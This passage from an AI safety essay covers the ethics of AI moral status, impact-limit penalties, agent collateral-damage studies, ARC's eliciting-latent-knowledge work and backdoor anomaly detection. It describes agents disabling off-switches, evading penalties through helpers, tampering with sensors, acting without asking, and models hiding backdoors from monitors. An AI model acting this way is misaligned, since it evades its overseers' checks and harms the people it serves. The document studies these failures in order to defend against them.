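Even an AI that is clearly a person might be unwelcome. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel argues that people generally shouldn't design such an AI to put human interests first, because a person with self-respect will sometimes resist. In *We should not make human-like AI*, Pruss (2026) opposes building AI that behaves like a human even if it clearly isn't a person, partly because it would evoke emotions that are appropriate only towards persons. In practice, the most usable part of the policy may be Joanna Bryson's earlier recommendation to build only robots that clearly lack full moral status.

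### What the policy would forbid

Schwitzgebel accepts that the policy could block some of the most advanced AI projects, perhaps until the science of consciousness has a breakthrough. He also doubts that major companies and governments will coordinate well enough to enforce it. The loss might extend beyond humans, since some of the forbidden systems might have had wonderful lives. But they might also have had no experiences, and creating them to find out would bring back the dilemma.

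How many systems this policy rules out depends on how sure developers have to be. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a strict version, which lets developers build a system only if they are certain it will not be conscious. Few advanced systems may pass that test. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask only that a system's moral status be clear, and they want more research on consciousness and ethics so that fewer systems count as unclear.

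Taxes would be milder than a ban. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests taxing systems in proportion to how uncertain their moral status is. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* suggests a tax that rises with the probability that a system deserves moral consideration. For an AI that was 95 percent likely to be a person, the first tax would be low, because the system's status is nearly clear, but the second would be close to its maximum. Only the first tax follows the logic of the excluded middle, while the second discourages creating artificial persons altogether.

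Developers might also avoid the features that make a system's moral status doubtful. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* gives the example of continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which some people treat as a sign of moral status. An external memory might serve some of the same purposes without raising the same doubts. But companies might learn to hide the signs while leaving any underlying experiences in place.

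There is little evidence that developers are trying to follow such a policy. The same essay's author knew of no investment in keeping these features from arising during training. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) reports that Anthropic has hired an AI welfare researcher. The article considers it premature to devote important resources to the subject. Welfare research could help a company recognise a debatable person, but it doesn't commit the company to not building one.

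### Who decides what is unclear

Experts disagree about when AI might become conscious. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent expected it by 2100. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all.

They also disagree about whether consciousness is the right test. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) follow the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom full membership of society depends on a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI without experiences could have both. If everyone agreed that such a system was unconscious, it would clearly be a tool on Schwitzgebel's premises, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would call it a person.

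The policy can accommodate much of this disagreement, because a system is debatable when people reasonably disagree about its moral status. Developers need to know only that serious theories imply very different answers about the system they plan to build, which is much easier to find out than which theory is right.

They would still need to know how much dissent is enough. For moral principles, Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest counting those accepted by at least a substantial minority of recognised experts or well-informed members of the public. A similar test for theories of consciousness would stop one researcher with an eccentric view from blocking a product, but it would give companies a reason to fund researchers likely to find their products clearly unconscious.

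People could also become confident without good evidence. Schwitzgebel warns that social reactions to AI may shape theories of consciousness, rather than the reverse. Someone who has owned such a system for years may feel sure that it is a tool, while someone who has befriended one may feel sure that it is a person. Legislators can also decide how to treat AI before anyone knows its moral status. Idaho and Utah, for example, have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. A company could still build Alpha under such laws, and nobody would know whether deleting it killed someone.

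## How keeping questions determinate differs from limiting impact

The excluded-middle policy forbids a company from building one Alpha in a locked room, running it for a week and deleting it. A rule that only limits how much an AI changes the world might allow this, because almost nothing outside the room would change.

Researchers have worked on impact limits for about a decade. An impact limit is a penalty or cap on how much an AI changes the world, or changes what anyone can do in it, relative to some baseline. Researchers hope that an AI with such a limit would be fairly safe even if its goal were badly chosen. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", and warns that low impact is hard to formalise.

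Impact limits and the determinacy rule both tend to keep the world close to the one people know. If limiting an AI's impact also kept every important question clear, the determinacy rule would be unnecessary.

### Comparing the world with one that has no AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI a goal of the form

*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* measures how well the AI does its task, such as filtering spam, *R* is the penalty for impact, and *μ* sets how much the penalty matters. *u* has a ceiling, so the AI can't accept a huge impact in exchange for a huge task score.

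Their baseline is a world in which the AI is never turned on. They imagine that the signal to turn it on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't. Since ¬*X* is possible, the AI can estimate what the world would be like if it had never been turned on.

To compare the two, they describe each possible world *w* by a list *V*(*w*) of the values of an enormous number of variables. One version of the penalty is

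*R* = the maximum over *w* of |P(*V*(*w*) | *X*) − P(*V*(*w*) | ¬*X*)|,

where P is the AI's own probability estimate. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". The variables might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that was taking over the world would have trouble doing so without disturbing some of them.

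Using probabilities to measure impact means an AI is barely penalized for large effects that nobody could have predicted. For example, an AI might serve apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. The penalty stays low because the choice of food barely changed the probabilities.

Taken literally, this formula can miss large changes, because with billions of variables, every individual list of values is very unlikely. Suppose a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different million are equally likely with it. The AI has changed the world drastically, but *R* is only one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as one option and mention softer versions. Half the sum of all the differences would work better in this example, because it equals 1.

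Choosing *μ* is also hard. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a small reduction could take the AI straight from inaction to danger, with no safe setting in between.

### Keeping other states within reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by the options an agent destroys. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus *β·d*(*s*; *s*′), where *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. One co-author, Ramana Kumar, later contributed to ARC's discussion, where he distinguished misleading observations from unsettled questions.

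How easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y* is

Reach(*x*; *y*) = the maximum over π of E[*γ*^*N*].

Here π is a policy, *N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes slow routes count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.9. If *γ* is 1, reachability is just the chance of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is then

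*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(Reach(*s*′; *z*) − Reach(*s*; *z*), 0),

summed over every state *z* in the set *S* of all states. Only losses count. If half of all states contain an intact vase, and a robot breaks the only vase there is, the penalty with *γ* = 1 is ½. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

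Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because nobody can get back to the starting state once the customer eats the sushi.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted prevents that, but causes another problem. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With discounting, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

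The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both kinds of behaviour. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step, and simulates both forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability also passed a third test, in which the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner.

Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing can be a poor standard. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have ruined them anyway.

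### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary rewards besides its main one. These can be random. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could expect to earn of auxiliary reward *i*, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

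PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*).

*R* is the main reward, *λ* sets the weight of the penalty, and SCALE(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty. The baseline is stepwise inaction. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off has become more able to pursue nearly every goal.

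The reasoning is that different goals tend to require the same means. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever its designers really wanted.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, saving a vase and then letting it break, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method succeeded in all five. The original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, and an agent without a penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. As few as five random rewards were enough in the crate test.

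A larger test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and nothing in its reward protects the green patterns nearby. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli gave the agent a single auxiliary reward from a network that compressed its observations into one number. They measured side effects by comparing where the green cells ended up with where they would have been if the world had evolved naturally.

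| SafeLife task | Reward, compared with an agent without the penalty | Side effects, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. But the agents were playing levels they had trained on, and their side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When Turner and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one unexpectedly gave worse results.

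None of these experiments bears directly on determinacy, because they contain no borderline cases. A SafeLife cell is either alive or dead, and a vase is either whole or broken.

### Impact limits for language-model agents

Some recent work still uses the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only harmful effects.

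Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. They also adjust the weight of the penalty after each step:

*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η*(*ℓ*ₜ − *α*),

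where *ℓ*ₜ is the observed harm, *α* is the rate of harm that people will tolerate and *η* is the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a failure and relaxes after a success, and the long-run rate of harm provably approaches the target. This solves much of the problem of choosing the weight, as long as somebody can observe each failure. If it is unclear whether a brain scan killed the patient, nobody can say what *ℓ*ₜ was.

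In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one team that harmed another, absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Automatic feedback that traced errors to the exact code responsible worked better, cutting the harmful share to 20.7 percent while the rate of favours rose to 87 percent. Many of the agents' mistakes therefore seem to have come from not knowing the consequences.

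Other researchers specify which changes the user has permitted instead of using a general measure of change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user's request authorised and counted any other change as collateral damage. The models caused collateral damage in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

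The worst results came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 percent of these runs they made a change without asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found something similar when training small models, none of which learned to ask on new tasks with an ambiguous contact.

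Those ambiguous requests have determinate answers, because Alice's colleague knows which email he meant. Models that guess when one question would settle the matter are unlikely to stop and ask when it is unclear what a person's answer would be about. The evidence comes from simple office tasks done by models that newer ones have replaced.

### Four cases

An action can have a large or small measured impact, and it can leave people's questions determinate or not. All four combinations are possible.

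| | Every listed question stays determinate | Some listed question becomes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Small measured impact** | Moving a chair to sweep under it, then putting it back | Copying one mind in a sealed laboratory |
| **Large measured impact** | Wiping out malaria | Merging the memories of everyone in a city |

Moving the chair passes every test. It doesn't noticeably change the probability of anything in Dhaka or Shanghai, and every state that was reachable still is. Attainable utility preservation gives a small penalty for the lost time. Afterwards, it is clearly the same chair in the same place.

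Wiping out malaria leaves important questions such as "is she alive?" as clear as before, and the answer is more often yes. But the measured impact is large. If the chance of fewer than 1,000 malaria deaths next year is 0.01 without the AI and 0.9 with it, the probabilities differ by 0.89 on that variable alone. Relative reachability also falls, because states with malaria parasites can no longer be reached.

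Suppose an AI could wipe out malaria at once, and let the discount factor be 0.99 per day. Under attainable utility preservation, most of the penalty for doing so comes from goals that can no longer be achieved. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for each day the parasites survive is worth 100 if the AI does nothing today and 0 if it wipes them out, so it adds 100 to the penalty. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for each day after the parasites are gone adds only about 1, because waiting would have delayed the rewards by just a day. The AI could avoid most of the penalty by keeping live parasites in a freezer, because it could then bring the disease back.

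The copied mind is the opposite case. Suppose an AI scans a volunteer without harming her and runs the copy on a computer in the laboratory. The question "how many people are in the building?" no longer has a clear answer, but the impact penalties are small. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is close to zero because the computer's electricity use is a negligible part of the county's total. Relative reachability with *γ* = 1 barely changes, because the AI can delete the copy and return the laboratory to its earlier state. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the AI for tying up one computer.

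Deleting the copy would not undo this. The laboratory would look just as it did that morning, but it would be unclear whether anybody had died there. Under an impact limit, the copying carries only a small penalty because the AI can reverse it, even though deleting the copy may be the worst part.

Merging a city's memories fails both tests. People would no longer know which of them was Alice, and phone calls, wages and traffic would all change. Unless the AI had kept separate records, the merger could not be undone. But replacing everyone's neurons with devices that did the same job, another exotic transformation on the same scale, might have a much smaller measured impact. People would go to work and buy shares as usual, so variables like those on Armstrong and Levinstein's list might hardly change, apart from those affected by making the devices.

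### Baselines and lists

The determinacy rule doesn't seem to need a baseline, because a state is either in the determinate range or outside it. But an AI that had to keep the world in that range could repeat the mistake of the agent in the sushi example, which had a reason to stop the customer from eating. If a woman chose to have her failing neurons replaced, the AI would have a reason to stop the surgeons.

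It would be better to hold the AI responsible only for the clarity that it removes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a general form for impact penalties that can express this:

Σ *w*ₓ · *f*(*V*ₓ(*s*′) − *V*ₓ(*s*)),

where *x* ranges over sources of value, *w*ₓ is a weight, *V*ₓ(*s*) is the value of the state *s* according to *x*, and *f* determines whether gains count as well as losses. For relative reachability, each *x* is a state. If each *x* is instead a question on the list, and *V*ₓ(*s*) is 1 when the question is determinate in *s* and 0 otherwise, the formula adds up the questions that the AI has made unclear. With *f*(*d*) = max(*d*, 0), the AI pays nothing for an operation that would have happened anyway, and nothing for making a question clearer.

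In this form, the determinacy rule is a kind of impact limit, so it shares two problems with other impact limits. It is hard to define "doing nothing," and it is unclear whether the baseline should stay fixed or move with each step, which matters most when change is slow.

The remaining difference is what the AI has to understand. The variables that Armstrong and Levinstein use don't need precise meanings. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange can be the output of a particular wire. If the exchange closed, the wire would carry noise or nothing, and the AI could still compare that with the output it would expect if nobody had turned the AI on. The auxiliary reward in SafeLife had no human meaning either.

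To keep questions determinate, an AI has to understand what they mean. For example, to notice that "is she alive?" no longer has a clear answer, it needs some grasp of how people use the word "alive", and its overseers need some way to check that grasp. Limiting impact has much easier requirements, which is its main practical advantage.

### When "power" and "side effect" come apart

Armstrong has since argued that this advantage depends on circumstances. People want an AI without too much power or too many side effects. They don't want to preserve attainable utility for its own sake, and the formula is useful because it normally tracks power and side effects. In an unfamiliar situation this correlation can fail. The concepts of "power" and "side effect" have then splintered, and an AI can score well on the formula while having a lot of power and causing many side effects.

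Turner and colleagues use a similar correlation to explain why one arbitrary reward worked in SafeLife. They suspect that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually makes most others harder too. That may be true of destroying a pattern of cells but not of everything a more capable AI could do.

Armstrong's main example is a robot that builds a helper. The robot wants to reach a blue button, and its one auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue the red button. It therefore programs the helper to assist or obstruct it just enough to keep its prospects the same if it ever heads straight for the red button. If the robot does anything else, the helper is free to do whatever the robot wants.

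Building this helper incurs no penalty, because the robot's own prospects of reaching the red button never change. The robot then stands still, which is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero by definition, whatever the helper does. The formula still measures what the robot could achieve by its own actions, but that is no longer a good guide to the robot's influence.

To fix this by counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own, designers would need to say what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that the robot might get the same result by pushing a boulder, and that it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it changed its mind. Many possible machines fall between a boulder and a second robot, and it may be unclear whether a given one is acting for the AI.

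Turner has been more optimistic, telling a reader who thought complex environments would need complex impact measures that there was already evidence of simple ones scaling well. The SafeLife experiment supports this for richer environments, but its agent could only move and create or destroy adjacent cells, so the experiment provides little evidence about building helpers.

Armstrong and Levinstein encountered an earlier form of the problem when they considered letting an AI learn the concept of low impact in one situation and apply it in another. Their example is the concept "nothing happens if the AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which matches low impact in every case where the AI is off. People can see that it is the wrong concept, but there is no easy way to exclude all such concepts in advance.

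An impact limit may therefore be reliable only while familiar correlations hold, which is roughly the condition the determinacy rule is meant to maintain. But the two conditions differ, since Armstrong's helper doesn't make it unclear whether anyone is alive or who they are. To protect an impact limit, people would need to add other questions to the list, such as "Has the AI built anything that is now doing its work?"

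### Following both rules

An AI could follow both rules at once. It would ask before acting unless its measured impact would stay below a cap and no listed question would become unclear. Separate conditions are safer than subtracting two penalties from the reward, because a large enough reward could outweigh both penalties.

The combination covers several gaps. The AI would have to ask before copying the volunteer's mind, even though the measured impact is tiny, and before killing everyone in a city, even though "are they alive?" would still have a clear answer. The determinacy condition also helps with Armstrong's robot, since it applies to the predicted state of the world and not to what the robot itself can do. The plan to build the helper would fail the test if the helper were going to copy minds, but not if it were only going to steal.

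Wiping out malaria would exceed the cap, but the AI would ask first and people would presumably agree, so the rule would require a conversation without preventing the cure. This is considerably better than a plain penalty, though the AI could still have to ask a great many questions about smaller benefits.

Designers could exempt effects they want from the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's message while limiting everything else it does, although the message itself could then be dangerous. In another of their schemes, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that has to deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be low, but together the two coordinates aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can walk around and discover each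 other.

Another option is to change the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. An impact limit could similarly compare the world with one where people had made every decision. Ordinary human projects would then be part of the baseline, but a cure that nobody could find without the AI would still count as a large change.

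Some harms are allowed both by a limit on impact and by a requirement that questions stay determinate. The marketer's paperclip advertisement has little measurable effect beyond one viewer, and questions like "is she alive?" still have clear answers. If a million AIs each show such an advertisement to one person, each can stay under its impact limit. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that low-impact AIs can have a large effect together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but say that this patches one problem and doesn't show that there are no more.

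Having two rules doesn't always provide two layers of protection. If the AI is wrong about whether merging a city's memories would leave people's identities clear, the impact cap will probably still make it ask. If it makes the same mistake about copying one mind in a sealed laboratory, the cap won't help.

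## Checking determinacy without a trusted translator

An AI that has to keep the answers to human questions clear must be able to tell which of its plans would make them unclear. Suppose a hospital's AI forecasts the effects of a new brain implant as millions of numbers, few of which correspond to anything people have a word for. Before the surgeons operate, somebody has to work out from those numbers whether "Is the patient still the same person?" will have a clear answer afterwards.

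This seems to lead in a circle:

1. To keep the world in the determinate range, somebody must judge each planned state before the AI brings it about.
2. The only full description of a planned state is in the AI's concepts, because forecast footage can look normal even if something strange has happened.
3. To judge from that description whether human questions have clear answers, somebody must translate it into human concepts.
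4. People can rely on the translation only if they have a trusted translator, a reporter known to state what the predictor represents.
5. They don't have one.

If all five statements are true, nobody can enforce the restriction. Keeping the world to clear cases requires a translator that can recognise unclear ones, but narrow elicitation was supposed to make the translator's job easier by limiting it to clear cases. Asking the AI whether a state will be clear doesn't help by itself, because its answer also comes from a reporter that may only be simulating what people would believe.

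In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to train a trusted translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but had a counterexample to every main family of proposals. Some entrants proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agreed with one another. That works only if some of the reporters are honest to begin with, and if simulators are easier to learn, selecting for agreement may favour the simulators.

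Other methods would start with a simple predictor, whose reporter might well be honest, and make both more complex in small steps. But at some point the predictor might begin to model the world in a completely new way, and adding a simulator for the new part could be simpler than extending the honest translator. ARC holds methods to a worst-case standard, so these counterexamples don't show that the methods would usually fail.

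Researchers have suggested several ways out of the circle, each of which denies one of the statements.

| Way out | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Trace causes back to a time before the AI acted | That people have to judge the planned state itself |
| Flag plans that work through unusual mechanisms | That people need a translation to spot trouble |
| Find concepts that any accurate model must contain | That a translation is reliable only if people already trust the translator |
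| Extend a cautious reporter step by step | That people can't get a trusted translator |
| Refuse plans that are far from any labelled example | That people need a translation to spot trouble |

### Following causes back to a familiar time

People know what the patient was like before the AI acted, and they learned it without the AI's help. They could ask how she will get from there to the state in the forecast, much as they could trace a strawberry's ancestry. That part of her history is ordinary if she will remember her wedding because she was there, but broken if the implant will supply the memory. If it is broken, people can reject the plan without deciding who she would be.

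This reduces what the translator has to do but doesn't remove the need for one. "Will this memory come from the wedding?" is still a question about the AI's forecast, and a reporter that simulates human beliefs would answer yes whenever the false memory was convincing enough. The advantage is that people need honest answers only to familiar kinds of question, not judgments about states nobody has seen before.

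Causal histories also pass through people and machines with their own goals. David Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, gives the example of food on a shop's shelves. Most shoppers would say the food is there because the staff are competent and it is their job to stack the shelves, without knowing where the shop buys it. Similarly, we could say the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to, but that would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

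The tracing would therefore have to continue inside the AI, and inside any person it hired or machine it built. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, never found out where the tracing was supposed to stop. An ARC researcher who answered Matolcsi's post in 2026 agreed that the group's methods don't guarantee anything about further AI systems that an aligned AI might build.

### Flagging unusual mechanisms

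The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mainly responded to the problem by looking for a test that needs no translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, starts with cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. A program would search for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings produce this pattern. The explanation could be far too complicated for people to understand. For each new plan, the program would test whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond appearing on camera.

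Suppose the explanation is that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the explanation fails. ARC argues that it would fail even if the replica were exact to the atom. The atoms of an undisturbed diamond stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the thief caused a huge disturbance that happened to produce the same arrangement. By the same reasoning, the test should detect it if somebody replaces the diamond one atom at a time, even though nobody can say whether it is still the same diamond.

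Real explanations would have many parts. In ARC's simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for *N* separate reasons, which have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N* in the training data. People don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones make up less than a share *ε* of the total. A set of reasons *S* is plausibly good if

Σ *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − *ε*) · Σ *p*ₖ over all reasons.

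A plan passes only if every plausibly good set can explain why the diamond appears safe.

Suppose that nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90 percent of the training cases, a guard stops a thief in 9.9 percent, and somebody tampers with the cameras in 0.1 percent. Let *ε* be 1 percent. If we exclude tampering, the other reasons cover 99.9 percent of cases, so the test flags tampering as possibly bad. If we exclude the guard, they cover only 90.1 percent, so a plan that relies on a guard passes. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5 percent of cases, the other reasons would cover 99.5 percent, and the test would flag a good guard too.

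To protect people, the program would check that they appear alive and well for the usual reason. A plan to replace their neurons one by one should fail this check, so nobody would have to decide whether they would still be the same people. A plan to give them an entirely new kind of vaccine might also fail.

### Experiments on hidden triggers

Researchers have mostly tested this approach on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model, such as labelling any picture with a small checkerboard in it as an aeroplane. The model can then give the same answer through two different mechanisms, and the experimenters know which one it used.

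Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start with a small set of inputs that they trust the model to process normally. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of its error, changes on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score for a new input *x* is the average, over all trusted inputs *z*, of

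Corr(*ℓ*(*z*), *ℓ*(*x*)),

where *ℓ* is the loss and the correlation runs across the altered models. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't explain the model's behaviour on *x*. The method measures the loss on *x* against the original model's own answer, so nobody has to know the right one.

Keenan and colleagues rate defences for image models with a score that rises when a defence blocks attacks and falls when it loses accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had poisoned 5 percent of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence 0.83. When they had poisoned only 0.1 percent, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, which isn't much better than doing nothing. For each test, the researchers also chose the cut-off that gave the best score, which someone facing an unknown anomaly couldn't do.

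The results on language models were stronger. Keenan and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. One model turned hostile whenever a user's biography showed they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on it, while the best detector that read the model's internal activations scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the scores were 1.00 and 0.91.

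An earlier experiment gave much less consistent results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment.

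The model had learned to behave differently on those last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. The detectors averaged 0.91 on the population questions for another model, Mistral 7B, but no detector worked well across all the models and tasks. In an earlier version of the experiment, some detectors had done well apparently by recognising the only name used for normal cases.

In these backdoor and quirky-model tests, every unusual mechanism produces an ordinary output, such as a wrong label or a hostile sentence. The tests therefore provide some evidence that a program can detect a changed mechanism without translating anything, but very little evidence that it would detect the changes that make human questions unclear. The method of Keenan and colleagues also needs examples in which people trust the mechanism as well as the answer. For a vault or a hospital, people would have to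 be sure that nothing strange was already happening in the training data.

### Good plans that work in new ways

Vaniver commented on Christiano's 2022 post setting out ARC's approach that the important cases are typically ones in which people want something done for an unusual reason. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, develops this into a detailed criticism. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down before the diamond leaves the vault. No such robots appeared in training. Matolcsi doubts that any test could treat the AI's defence as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still treat tampering as unusual. Even a thief whose drill differs slightly from those in training might be flagged as an anomaly.

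ARC had foreseen a version of this problem and suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings instead share an earlier cause, the thief's plan. A program could therefore accept a strange defence as long as the two readings still agreed because the diamond was there.

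Matolcsi discusses a related idea that relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI plans to tamper with two cameras and somebody deletes half the actions in its plan, the predictor might forecast that one camera will show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the AI instead plans to lock the door, deleting that action leads to a theft that both cameras show. A forecast of contradictory footage would therefore be a sign of tampering.

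But an AI that honestly protects two cameras from a thief would also fail this test, because deleting half of its work leaves one camera for the thief to tamper with. An AI that hires somebody to tamper might pass, because deleting the hiring prevents the tampering. The number of possible deletions also grows quickly with the number of actions. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, although Matolcsi expects that a clever search could deal with this.

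The deletion test would be particularly poor at protecting determinacy. If an AI replaces a diamond's atoms one at a time, deleting half of the replacements leaves a stone that is half original, and every camera still shows a diamond. The same is true if surgeons replace a patient's neurons one by one. Neither case produces a contradiction, because nobody has faked a reading.

Matolcsi's more basic complaint is that nobody has an algorithm for any of this. ARC takes the criticism seriously and recommends Matolcsi's posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One of its researchers replied in 2025 that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it has mostly been set aside because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

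ARC now concentrates on explaining why neural networks work at all. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50 percent chance that people can find such explanations efficiently for large models. The director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

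### Concepts that any accurate model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents suggests that a translation might sometimes be reliable for mathematical reasons, without anyone having to trust the translator. Under the conditions described earlier, a person's concept must be a function of the AI's variable. The usefulness of this guarantee here depends partly on how quickly it weakens when the conditions hold only approximately.

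Let *h* be the human concept and *a* the AI's variable. Suppose that either of two observations, on its own, leaves at most *ε* bits of uncertainty about *h*, and that the two observations still share *δ* bits of information once *a* is known. Then the uncertainty about *h* that remains after somebody learns *a* satisfies

*H*(*h* | *a*) ≤ *δ* + 2*ε*.

This is because at most *ε* bits of uncertainty about *h* remain after learning *a* and then the first observation. The first observation removes at most *δ* + *ε* bits, because anything it reveals about *h* is either shared with the second observation or not revealed by it.

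The two observations here are the camera and the pressure plate, and *h* is whether the diamond is in the vault. If a thief steals it in 1 percent of cases and both sensors always show the theft, *ε* is zero, so an AI whose variable accounts for the link between the sensors must represent the theft in some form. If the thief instead always fakes both readings, neither sensor reduces the total uncertainty about the diamond, which is about 0.08 bits. The bound is then at least 0.16 bits, which is more than the total, so it allows the AI's variable to contain no information about the theft.

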